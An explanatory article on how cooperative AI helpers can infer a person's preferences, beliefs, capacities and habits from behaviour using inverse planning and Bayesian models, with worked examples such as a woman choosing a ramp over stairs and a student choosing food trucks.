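# Inferring latent psychological constructs from behaviour for cooperative AI agents

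## What does it mean to infer a person's mind from what they do?

Inferring a person's mind from behaviour means estimating things nobody can observe directly, such as the person's wants, beliefs and abilities, from their visible actions. People do this constantly, and since the 1970s psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to describe how it works, partly so that machines that help people can do it too. An invented example shows the difficulty. A woman works in a building whose front door is well above street level. She can reach it by a short staircase in one minute or by a long ramp in three, and every morning she takes the ramp. An AI helper on her phone, which plans her routes and can pass requests to the building's manager, has to decide what to do for her.

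She may dislike stairs. In that case she has chosen the ramp, and the helper should mostly leave her alone, though it could mention the stairs when she is about to miss a meeting. If she is unable to climb stairs, mentioning them is useless and a little insulting. The helper should instead ask the manager to clear ice off the ramp and find a step-free way into the next building she has to visit. She may also not know about the staircase because it is round a corner from her bus stop, in which case one sentence from the helper would save her two minutes a day. Or she may have started the job while builders had the staircase closed, learned the ramp, and never looked again. The helper should then tell her once that the staircase has reopened and leave the choice to her, since a route she walks without thinking may still suit her.

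Her behaviour is the same in every case, but help that suits one case can be useless or offensive in another. The dislike, the inability, the gap in her knowledge and the leftover habit are all *latent constructs*, which are properties that nobody observes but that an observer posits to explain a person's behaviour.

### From mind to action

A helper needs some account of how a person with a given mind would behave before it can reason back from the ramp to the woman's mind. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call this account a *forward model*. It predicts someone's actions from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires. An *inverse model* infers those beliefs, goals and desires from the actions.

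Researchers often write the forward model as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen (2024) list its four parts as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*. S is the set of *states*. A state is everything about the present situation that matters for the decision, which here means where the woman stands and whether the staircase is open. A is the set of actions, "stairs" and "ramp". T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. For most people, "stairs" almost certainly leads to the front door, but for someone who cannot climb, it does not. R is the *reward*, a number for how good or bad it is to take a given action in a given state. Rewards can be negative. Counted in minutes lost, the reward here is −3 for the ramp and −1 for the stairs, minus a further amount for any discomfort the stairs cause her.

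The same four parts can also describe much richer activities. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot has a cost of 1.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written P(a|s). "Always the ramp" is a policy, and so is "stairs when late, otherwise the ramp". Since an action can pay off later, a planner looking for the best policy cannot just compare immediate rewards. It works with the value V of a state instead:

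V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of being in a state is the reward of the best available action plus the value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The quantity in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s. Both of the woman's routes end at the same door, so if arriving has a value of zero, Q is −3 for the ramp and −1 for the stairs, minus any discomfort.

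An MDP doesn't fit the woman who has never noticed the staircase, because it assumes that the person can see the whole state. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, covers her case. Part of the state is hidden from her, and she acts on the probabilities she assigns to the possibilities, given what she has observed. If she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of a staircase round the corner, going to look is not worth the walk, and the ramp is a sensible choice even though it is slower. Baker and colleagues kept to agents who see everything, partly because the computation is much simpler. Optimal planning in a POMDP is intractable, so an observer has to approximate it.

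People also fail to take the best action every time, and a forward model needs room for that. The common device is *softmax choice*:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Better actions are exponentially more probable, but worse ones still occur, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best. Take a woman who cares about nothing except minutes. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin. At β = 1 she takes the slow ramp on about 12% of mornings, and at β = 3 on about one morning in 400. Now suppose that stairs cause her discomfort worth four minutes, so that they come to −5 in all. At β = 1 she takes the ramp on 88% of mornings.

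An observer may be tempted to set β low, because a low enough value lets them attribute almost any action to sloppiness. Baker and colleagues point out that a low value fits most sequences of actions moderately well but none of them closely.

### From action to mind

*Bayes' rule* turns the forward model around:

P(θ|x) = P(x|θ) P(θ) / P(x)

Here θ is a hypothesis about the woman and x is what the helper has seen her do. P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the helper has watched her. P(x|θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of that behaviour if the hypothesis were true, which the forward model supplies. P(θ|x) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the helper has seen her behaviour. Dividing by P(x) makes the posteriors add up to one.

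Suppose the helper starts out thinking that a dislike of stairs is the most likely explanation. The priors are invented, and the 88% comes from the softmax example above. Under each of the other hypotheses, she takes the ramp every time, and each morning's choice is independent of the last.

| Hypothesis about the woman | Prior | Chance of the ramp each morning | Posterior after 1 morning | Posterior after 10 mornings |
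|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes stairs | 40% | 88% | 37.0% | 15.8% |
| Cannot climb stairs | 10% | 100% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| Does not know of the staircase | 20% | 100% | 21.0% | 28.1% |
| Keeps a route from when it was closed | 30% | 100% | 31.5% | 42.1% |

If she cared only about minutes and took the ramp by mistake, the probability of ten mistakes in a row would be about six in ten billion, so the helper can discard that hypothesis. The dislike of stairs also becomes less likely, because a person with that dislike and a β of 1 would have taken the stairs about once in eight mornings. The size of that drop depends heavily on the numbers, and it would nearly disappear with a stronger dislike or a higher β. The relative probabilities of the remaining three hypotheses are still one to two to three, as they were at the start, and would stay the same even after ten years of mornings like these.

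We can learn more about why the woman acts as she does by seeing her in changed circumstances than by seeing her repeat the same choice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Janice, who makes tea on a day when the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may not feel like climbing. The next day she uses a stool to reach the tea while the coffee is higher still, which is slight evidence that she prefers tea. On the third day both jars are within easy reach and she takes the coffee, so her earlier choices had more to do with effort than with taste. The equivalent at the office would be a morning when ice closes the ramp. If the woman then walks up the stairs, we can rule out the hypothesis that she cannot climb them, whatever its prior was.

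Baker and colleagues compare the task to vision, where the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning that the data alone do not determine an answer, and people solve them only by using a great deal of prior knowledge. In the table, for example, three hypotheses predict the ramp every time, so only the prior distinguishes between them.

### Theory of mind, in people and in machines

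Psychologists call the human form of this ability *theory of mind*. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term for attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and can be used to predict what others will do. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing a purpose to the actor, but they acknowledged that this experiment could not rule out that she was completing sequences she already knew. A standard illustration of theory of mind in people is false belief. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya et al., 2025) describes someone searching for an object that another person has moved without their knowledge. An observer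 who knows the new location still expects the search to start in the old one. The helper must likewise distinguish its own map of the building from the woman's.

Interest in building machines with this ability goes back to early work on *plan recognition*, the task of working out someone's plan from a few of its steps. In the same year as the chimpanzee study, *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions into a plan. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) treated the task as the inverse of planning and named providing help as one of its uses. In one of its examples, somebody gets a gun, which fits both a hunting trip and a bank robbery. If the person also goes to a bank, Kautz's logic implies robbery, because a single plan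 then covers both observations. The logic cannot take into account that robbers are rare. Kautz acknowledged that probabilistic methods have an advantage here, because they can give some plans a higher prior than others.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked a related question about MDPs, which was how to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. They also recognised the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues brought these ideas into cognitive science as *inverse planning*, which means inferring the mental states that would have led a planner to the observed actions. They compared these inferences with the judgments of human observers.

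### Why cooperative AI wants it

*Cooperative AI* is the study of how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list understanding among the capabilities it needs, along with communication, commitments and institutions. They define understanding as adequately taking into account the predicted consequences of actions, another's predicted behaviour, or the factors behind that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences.

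That definition is broad enough to cover both a helper that only forecasts "ramp again tomorrow" and one that has worked out why. It also covers fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move, because the rule suits the way other players tend to respond. However, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, call such rules inflexible automata that lack a theory of mind.

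Even if predicting what people will do counts as understanding them, an agent has reason to infer the causes of their behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues concede that stable cooperation requires only a good enough grasp of the other party's strategy, meaning what they would do in response to anything that might happen. But they doubt that an agent can get this from behaviour alone. In most games the space of possible strategies is too large to compute over, nobody can observe a strategy, and people sometimes have reasons to misrepresent theirs. Beliefs and preferences offer a way round these problems because they carry over to new situations. A helper that has watched a woman use a ramp every morning for a year hasn't seen what she does in a building that has only stairs, but if it knows she cannot climb them, it can predict that she won't try.

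Their examples from driving have the same form. A self-driving car would benefit from inferring whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it, since pedestrians who have seen the car and those who haven't may look identical until one steps off the kerb. Preferences matter just as much, even when everyone means well. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing what to work on. One is happy with either of two problems as long as they work together, while the other wants one problem in particular. If the easygoing researcher doesn't know this and picks the wrong problem, both are worse off.

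Ho and Griffiths add that needs and desires vary between people and situations, so a machine meant to assist people has to infer them from what people do. Zhi-Xuan, in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, gives a longer list of uses for such inference, in which machines also coordinate plans with people, infer the intentions behind their words, and learn their norms and values.

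To help the woman well, an agent needs more than a correct estimate of her mind, because she will respond to the help. In *Towards machines that understand people*, Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue that a cooperative agent must also predict how people adapt to what it does. They propose deriving those predictions from computational rationality, the theory that people behave about as well as their limits allow. A helper that mentions the staircase has to expect the woman to act differently tomorrow, or to be somewhat irritated if it guessed wrong.

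Another difficulty is that the possible explanations can't all be listed in advance. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes current models of other people's beliefs and goals as limited and short-term, whereas a long collaboration keeps raising considerations that nobody could have foreseen. The woman may take the ramp because a colleague she has fallen out with smokes on the staircase every morning. The table doesn't include that hypothesis, and observing her on more mornings would not add it.

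## What would a distribution over latent constructs contain?

Each of the four explanations for why the woman takes the ramp involves a different kind of latent construct. A dislike of stairs is part of her *subjective utilities*, or how much she values outcomes after subtracting the burden of reaching them. An inability to climb is a limit on her *capacities*, and not knowing about the staircase is a gap in her *beliefs*. The route she learned during the building work is an example of *environmental adaptation*, the fit between a person's policy and the surroundings in which they learned it.

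Several of these can be true of her at once. She might dislike stairs a little, get out of breath easily and have learned the ramp while the staircase was closed. A helper therefore needs probabilities for whole combinations:

P(U, b, c, w | x)

U is her utilities, b her beliefs, c her capacities, w the surroundings that shaped her habits, and x, as before, what the helper has seen her do. Most observers also include the softmax parameter β.

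Working models usually include only some of these entries. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a person by their initial beliefs about the world, their utility function, how steeply they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee their own future choices, and how noisy their choices are. The posterior is a joint distribution over all five, but it leaves out memory limits and the environment in which the person learned to act.

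### Subjective utilities

In the simplest models, utility is reward minus cost. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) gives a more general form, in which the utility function U assigns a number to a whole *history*, the sequence of everything a person observed and did.

A utility function covers attitudes to risk and delay as well as likes and dislikes. In *Rationality*, a textbook chapter on how people use computers, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe a choice between £50 for certain and an even chance of £100. Some people consistently take the certain £50, although the two options are worth the same on average, and nobody can call that a mistake without knowing how those people feel about risk. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models impatience by multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the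 person's discount rate. For example, a person with k = 1 might choose between a treat worth 6 and a treat worth 10 that comes a day later. Three days before the first treat, the discounted values are 1.5 and 2, so the person plans to wait. When the first treat becomes available, the values are 6 and 5, so the person takes it. An observer who didn't account for k would mistake this reversal for a change in tastes.

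People also care about what happens to others. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how an observer infers another person's social preferences from ambiguous choices. These preferences vary by degree, so the model approximates the distribution with a grid of possible values.

A taste for coffee may last for years, while the effort of climbing a ladder can change between morning and evening. Many models nevertheless hold U fixed throughout the observation period. They also have to separate rewards from costs, which is difficult because an action reveals only the balance between them. Infants can do a version of this. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark that tests machines on basic psychological reasoning, draws on experiments by Liu and colleagues in which infants inferred which goal an agent preferred from how much effort it was willing to make. Effort can also reflect the surroundings. Infants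 who see an agent jump and land behind a screen infer that the screen hides an obstacle, so the jump need not mean that the agent wanted its goal especially badly.

### Beliefs and capacities

A person's belief is itself a probability distribution over states of the world, so the observer needs a distribution over distributions. Beliefs change faster than anything else on the list, because every new observation revises them. For someone with perfect memory the revision is

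b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum over s, the states the person might have been in, updates the old belief b to account for the last action a. The factor O(o | s′) then weights each new state s′ by the probability of the person's latest observation o in that state.

Someone looking for a phone thinks it is in the kitchen with probability 60% and in the bedroom with probability 40%. They glance round the kitchen and don't see it, but they would miss it one time in five if it were there. The kitchen now has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 against 0.40 for the bedroom, so its probability falls to 23%. The bedroom is now the sensible place to go, but they look in the kitchen again.

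Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) explain behaviour like this in *More Than Irrational*, which also uses the example of a lost phone. They add a memory process, with a limit θ specific to each person, that can corrupt the record of what the person has seen and done. The person then forms beliefs by Bayes' rule from the corrupted record and chooses well given those beliefs. Someone who has forgotten the first glance is back at 60% for the kitchen, so a second look is reasonable. Because a change in a memory changes every conclusion drawn from it, the one-step formula above no longer works, and the model has to recompute the belief from the entire remembered history. Zhu and colleagues jointly infer θ, which stays fixed for each person, and the contents of memory, which can change at every step.

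A memory limit is one example of a capacity. Lewis and colleagues define capacities broadly, as properties of the machinery that turns perceptions into actions, and see no need to separate cognitive limits from other kinds. Other examples are noise in the senses and muscles and the time elementary mental operations take. Mathematically, a capacity restricts the set of policies a person could carry out.

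An observer can easily mistake a limited capacity for an odd belief. The person who searched the kitchen twice may have forgotten the first search, or may remember it perfectly but have little confidence in their own eyes. If they think a glance finds a phone that is there only one time in five, the kitchen is still the more likely place after the first look, with a probability of 55%. An observer whose distribution includes neither possibility would have to attribute the second search to carelessness and lower β.

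### The surroundings a person learned in

Hornbæk and colleagues report that people looking at a phone app tend to look first at the top left of the screen. They attribute this to people's past experience with apps that put informative things there. If a new app has its main button at the bottom right, these people will probably look in the wrong place first. The habit is still a good one for phone apps in general, even though it wastes a moment in this app.

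To represent this, Lewis and colleagues distinguish the environment where someone observes the behaviour from the *adaptation environments*, a probability distribution over the environments that shaped the policy. These can be the practice trials of an experiment, a lifetime of reading English, or the conditions in which a species evolved. Policies therefore usually adapt more slowly than beliefs change. Hornbæk and colleagues estimate that single actions in information search take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, while behaviour adapts over minutes, hours or days.

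An observer who ignores the person's past may attribute the glance at the top left to an interest in logos or to poor eyesight. Adaptation is harder to distinguish from belief, since the phone user could equally be said to expect information at the top left. In practice, a belief about the present screen can change as soon as the person looks at it, while a habit can persist even after the person knows it no longer fits. The woman who learned to use the ramp during the building work might keep using it for weeks after reading that the staircase had reopened.

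### Deriving the policy

The list so far has no entry for the policy, although the policy is what produces the behaviour. *Computational rationality* is the reason it can be left out. If people do what is best for them within the limits of their cognition, as Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, assume of computer users, an observer can calculate the policy from the other entries:

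π* = arg max over π in Π(c) of E[ U(h) | π, w ]

Π(c) is the set of policies that a person with capacities c could carry out, and h is the history that results from following one of them. E[…] is the average over the surroundings w and over chance. π* is the policy in Π(c) that gives the person the highest average utility in the surroundings they adapted to. The person then applies π* to their current beliefs.

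The calculation greatly reduces the number of unknowns the observer has to infer. Suppose someone is searching a menu of 20 commands. A policy that gives the probability of looking at each command next, depending on which one the person is looking at now, has 20 × 19 = 380 free parameters. An observer who could set them all freely could fit almost any pattern of eye movements and would learn nothing about the person. Hornbæk and colleagues instead specify the problem, suggesting a reward such as 100 for finding the right command and a penalty such as 1 for each wrong one. A reinforcement learning program then tries behaviours, typically millions of them, in a simulated menu until it learns which eye movements earn the most reward. If the menu is in random order, it learns to scan systematically. If the menu is alphabetical, the theory predicts that people will jump to roughly the right place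 and read on from there.

Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, recommend setting such problems up as POMDPs and using reinforcement learning to approximate the best policy. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* contrasts computational rationality with ACT-R, a general model of the mind's mechanisms that encourages researchers to write the policy by hand. The advantage of deriving the policy is that its predictions can turn out to be wrong. In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, researchers set a model's parameters from one task that measured decision-making and another that measured noise in people's movements. They then calculated the best strategy for a third task, which involved reaching, rather than choosing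 one to fit the data.

Lewis and colleagues show how the method can inform a dispute about capacities. In a classic experiment, people respond aloud to a tone and press a button for a visual pattern. They earn more for being fast and lose points for responding in the wrong order. They tend to delay the second response, and psychologists disagree about whether this is because the mind can select only one response at a time or because people wait on purpose to keep the responses in order. An earlier analysis by Howes, Lewis and Vera compared two simulated minds that differed only in whether they could select several responses at once. Each used the program that scored best for it under the same points scheme, so any difference in their predicted reaction times came from the limit on selecting responses.

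Lewis and colleagues have the scientist solve the optimisation problem, so people need not solve it in their heads. A person's policy may have come from practice, instruction, culture or evolution. This partly answers critics such as Gigerenzer and Todd, who objected that optimisation is too hard to compute.

A more serious objection is that almost any behaviour is optimal for someone with suitable wants, limits and history. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, acknowledge that their approach assumes optimality and does not test it. When a prediction fails, researchers revise their account of the person's limits, experience or utilities and try again. The paper also cites Bowers and Davis's complaint that such models rest on arbitrary priors and utility functions. In the laboratory, researchers can reduce this problem by rewarding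 people with points, which partly fixes U in advance. The policy follows from U, c and w, but a helper watching somebody at home has to infer all three from the same few actions.

### Why the distribution has to be joint

The story of Janice and her hot drinks shows why an observer cannot estimate each construct separately. Zhang and colleagues tell it without numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Janice prefers either tea or coffee, her preferred drink gives her a utility of 1 and the other 0, and climbing subtracts either 0 or 2. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 25%, and β is 2.

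On the first day the tea is within reach, the coffee is on a high shelf, and she takes tea. If she prefers coffee but dislikes climbing, coffee is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and tea is worth 0, so her probability of choosing tea is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. The second column of the table gives this probability for every combination. The priors are equal, so dividing each entry by the column's total, 2.878, gives the posterior. On a later day both jars are within reach and she takes coffee. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of that choice and dividing by the new total, 0.384, gives the last column.

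| Hypothesis about Janice | Chance of tea, coffee up high | Posterior after she takes tea | Chance of coffee, both in reach | Posterior after she takes coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, climbing costs 0 | 0.881 | 0.306 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| Prefers tea, climbing costs 2 | 0.998 | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.108 |
| Prefers coffee, climbing costs 0 | 0.119 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.095 |
| Prefers coffee, climbing costs 2 | 0.881 | 0.306 | 0.881 | 0.702 |

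After the first day, the probability that she prefers tea is 0.306 + 0.347 = 0.65, and the probability that she finds climbing costly is also 0.65. After the second choice, the probability that she prefers coffee is 0.80, and the probability that she finds climbing costly rises to 0.81, even though that choice involved no climbing. Choosing coffee suggests that she prefers it, so she probably chose tea earlier to avoid climbing to the shelf.

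An observer who had kept only the two separate figures of 0.65 would have left the estimate for climbing unchanged, because taking coffee from a low shelf is equally likely whatever climbing costs her. The connection between the two constructs exists only in the joint distribution. The two are still connected at the end, when the probability that she both prefers coffee and finds climbing costly is 0.70. If they were independent, it would be 0.80 × 0.81, or about 0.65.

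Zhang and colleagues tested whether people make inferences of this kind. They showed ten participants eight sets of five images, one image at a time. Each set showed a new robot moving across a grid to a red or blue charging station, sometimes around walls. Participants knew that the robot preferred one station but also wanted to save energy, so it might settle for the nearer one. After every image, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely the robot was to prefer each station. In one set, the robot kept going to the red station, which was always closer, and only the fifth image revealed that it preferred blue.

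The model simulated a robot with many pairs of rewards for the two stations and compared each simulated path with the real one. Pairs that produced similar paths became more probable, and the posterior after one image served as the prior for the next. The model's ratings accounted for 78% of the variation in the participants' average ratings (R² = 0.78), although the researchers had not tuned the model to the participants' answers. The two sets of ratings differed mainly in that the model's were more cautious.

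The study had only ten participants, though Zhang and colleagues expected them to agree with one another and report that they did. The model's task was also easier than that of Janice's observer, because the researchers had fixed the penalty for movement and left only the two rewards to infer. The model's cautious ratings are also hard to interpret, because they came from the average inferred reward for each station, scaled so that the two added up to one. A rating near one half could therefore reflect either uncertainty about which station the robot preferred or high confidence that the robot had only a slight preference.

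### Single guesses and population priors

Any single number has a similar problem. After Janice's first choice, the most probable hypothesis is that she prefers tea and finds climbing costly. An observer who kept only that hypothesis would give her a 12% chance of taking coffee when both jars are in reach. The full distribution gives 38%, because it allows for the 35% chance that she prefers coffee. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, since the average cost of climbing after the first day is 1.3, which matches none of the four hypotheses. A single guess also leaves out the uncertainty, which a helper needs to know before it moves the jars.

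The prior matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every memory limit they consider as equally likely. An observer who knows something about people in general can choose a better one. Suppose that only one person in ten finds climbing as hard as the example assumes. The same two choices then raise the probability that Janice finds it that hard from 10% to 32%, compared with 81% under equal priors. Both figures are correct given their priors, but a helper that had learned about people in a care home would draw a different conclusion from one that had learned about people in a climbing club.

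Facts about a population can also mislead an observer about an individual. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine a man called John with a 70% chance of answering a test question correctly, given his intelligence. This could mean that John would succeed 70% of the time, or that 70% of people of his intelligence always succeed and the rest always fail. Data from many people who each answer once cannot distinguish the two.

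If a helper knows only that 70% of new employees took the stairs on their first day, it can't tell how likely someone who took them is to take them again the next day. The chance is 70% if each employee chooses afresh every morning with a 70% chance of the stairs, but 100% if each has a fixed habit. A good population prior therefore has to describe separately how much people differ from each other and how much each person varies from day to day.

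### Real causes or useful summaries?

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have long disputed whether latent variables exist. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the standard models make sense only if they do. In what they call a *reflective* model, the indicators depend on the latent variable. Dominant people, for example, are more inclined to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a *formative* model, the latent variable depends on its indicators. Researchers build socioeconomic status out of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status. Inverse planning uses a reflective model, because its forward model runs from wants and beliefs to actions.

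Borsboom and colleagues also argue that people can be wrong about a quantity only if it has a true value. They apply this to Bayesian statistics. A prior's probabilities add up to one, so anyone who uses it is certain that the true value lies in the range it covers. By that argument, an observer with a distribution over Janice's climbing cost has assumed that the cost has a true value.

A model can fit the data even if its latent variable does not exist. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were answers to test questions, fit a standard model of ability perfectly. They also point out that the data psychologists normally use for the five-factor model of personality, in which people differ by degree on five traits, would fit a model with six distinct types of person equally well.

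A real latent variable may explain differences between people without causing anything within any one person. Height can do both. It could explain why Einstein failed to reach a high shelf, and giving him platform shoes would have the same effect as replacing him with a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this. Two people with the same score may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he cannot rotate it in his mind. In simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, a model with one or two latent variables fitted a population very well even though most of its members had a different structure. Borsboom and colleagues think that passing states such as mood or arousal may work the same way within people as between them. They expect that most constructs do not, and they think highly stable traits cannot explain an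 individual's behaviour at all.

Jonas and Markon (2016), in *A Descriptivist Approach to Trait Conceptualization and Inference*, treat latent variables as economical summaries of data that need not be causes. They recommend choosing the summary that minimises the information needed to represent the data. On this view, "climbing costs Janice 2" is shorthand for a pattern in her choices, and the observer should find the shortest description that still captures the pattern.

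An AI observer that takes the realist view has to accept that its account of Janice could be false even if it has predicted every drink so far. It should watch her in particular, over time and in varied conditions, and check what happens when the supposed cause changes, for instance by offering her a sturdier ladder. An observer that only summarises her choices can skip those checks as long as it describes the choices compactly. But if she made every recorded choice with the same wobbly ladder, the summary gives the observer no grounds for expecting a sturdier one to change what she drinks.

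## How does inverse planning recover desires and beliefs from actions?

An observer can infer a joint distribution over a person's desires and beliefs by considering many possible combinations of the two and estimating how likely each combination would have been to produce the person's actions. In 2009, Baker and colleagues applied this approach to goals. Participants watched an animated figure move through a maze and judged which object it was heading for. The model assumed that the figure would try to reach its goal with a low total penalty. Each step north, south, east or west added 1 to the penalty, and each diagonal step added √2. Standing still added 1, which gave the figure a reason to keep moving.

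The calculation has five steps:

1. List the hypotheses about the person, with a prior probability for each.
2. For each hypothesis, solve the planning problem that such a person would face. This gives the value Q of every action open to them.
3. Turn those values into probabilities with softmax choice, and look up the probability of the action the person took.
4. Update the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule.
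5. When the person acts again, return to step 2 with the new probabilities as priors.

Baker and colleagues began their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand that nobody noticed. To cover such cases, they built versions of their model with changing goals and with subgoals. But the figures in their mazes could see everything, so the model could not represent mistaken beliefs or explain a woman who turned back because she had wrongly expected a bakery to be open.

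### The truck that was not there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to beliefs. Its main example is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks sometimes come, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, so at least one is always missing. As the student leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one.

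People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, although there is no Mexican truck anywhere in the scene. They also conclude that he had expected to find one behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusions with this formula:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

D stands for the student's desires, S for the situation, P for what he perceives and A for what he does. B₀ stands for his beliefs before he looks, and B₁ for his beliefs afterwards. The last factor is the prior. Pr(P | S) is the probability that he sees a particular thing from where he stands, and the model assumes he notices everything in his line of sight. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how he revises his beliefs after seeing it. Pr(A | B₁, D) is softmax choice again, applied to a plan that makes sense given what he now believes and wants.

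A small version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 6, his second choice 3 and his last choice 0. Looking behind the building subtracts 1, coming back subtracts another 1, and β is 2. A student who "expects Mexican" gives the Mexican truck an 80% chance of being there and the Lebanese truck 20%, and one who "expects Lebanese" reverses these probabilities.

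Suppose a student likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and expects the Mexican truck to be there. If he looks, he has an 80% chance of a meal worth 6 and a 20% chance of walking back for one worth 3 − 1 = 2. Looking is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 4.2, while stopping at the Korean truck is worth 3. He walks past the Korean truck with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.4)) = 0.917. The table starts from six equally probable hypotheses.

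| Order of preference | Expects | Chance of walking past | Posterior after he walks past | Chance of turning back | Posterior after he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.917 | 0.450 | 0.982 | 0.884 |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.982 | 0.080 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Mexican | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.917 | 0.450 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
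| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.018 |

When the student walks past the Korean truck, the observer learns that he probably expects to find his favourite food behind the building, but cannot tell whether that is Mexican or Lebanese. When he turns back, the probability that he likes Mexican best rises to 96%, and the probability that he expected to find it rises to 90%. The observer infers his belief from the detour, which would have been a poor plan for someone who preferred Mexican food but expected the Lebanese truck.

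### How closely the model matches people's judgments

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 78 short animations of this kind, which varied in the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, the starting point and the path. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, at the start, that each possible truck (or none) was in the far spot. The researchers analysed 73 of the animations, leaving out five in which the path made no sense for any rational student. The results therefore don't cover how people interpret behaviour that breaks the model's main assumption.

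In the second experiment, which reversed the problem, 176 participants knew that a man preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but they could not see where the three food carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might also be closed. Participants watched him search the corridors and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was. In one case, he looked north, went west, and came back to eat in the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. A helper could use the same reasoning to learn about a corridor where it has no camera.

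Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. *TrueBelief* assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. *NoCost* assumes walking takes no effort. *MotionHeuristic* does not represent mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as movement towards a parking spot, using weights the researchers fitted to participants' answers. The table shows correlations between each model's predictions and the average human ratings, on scenarios the researchers did not use to fit the model.

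| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

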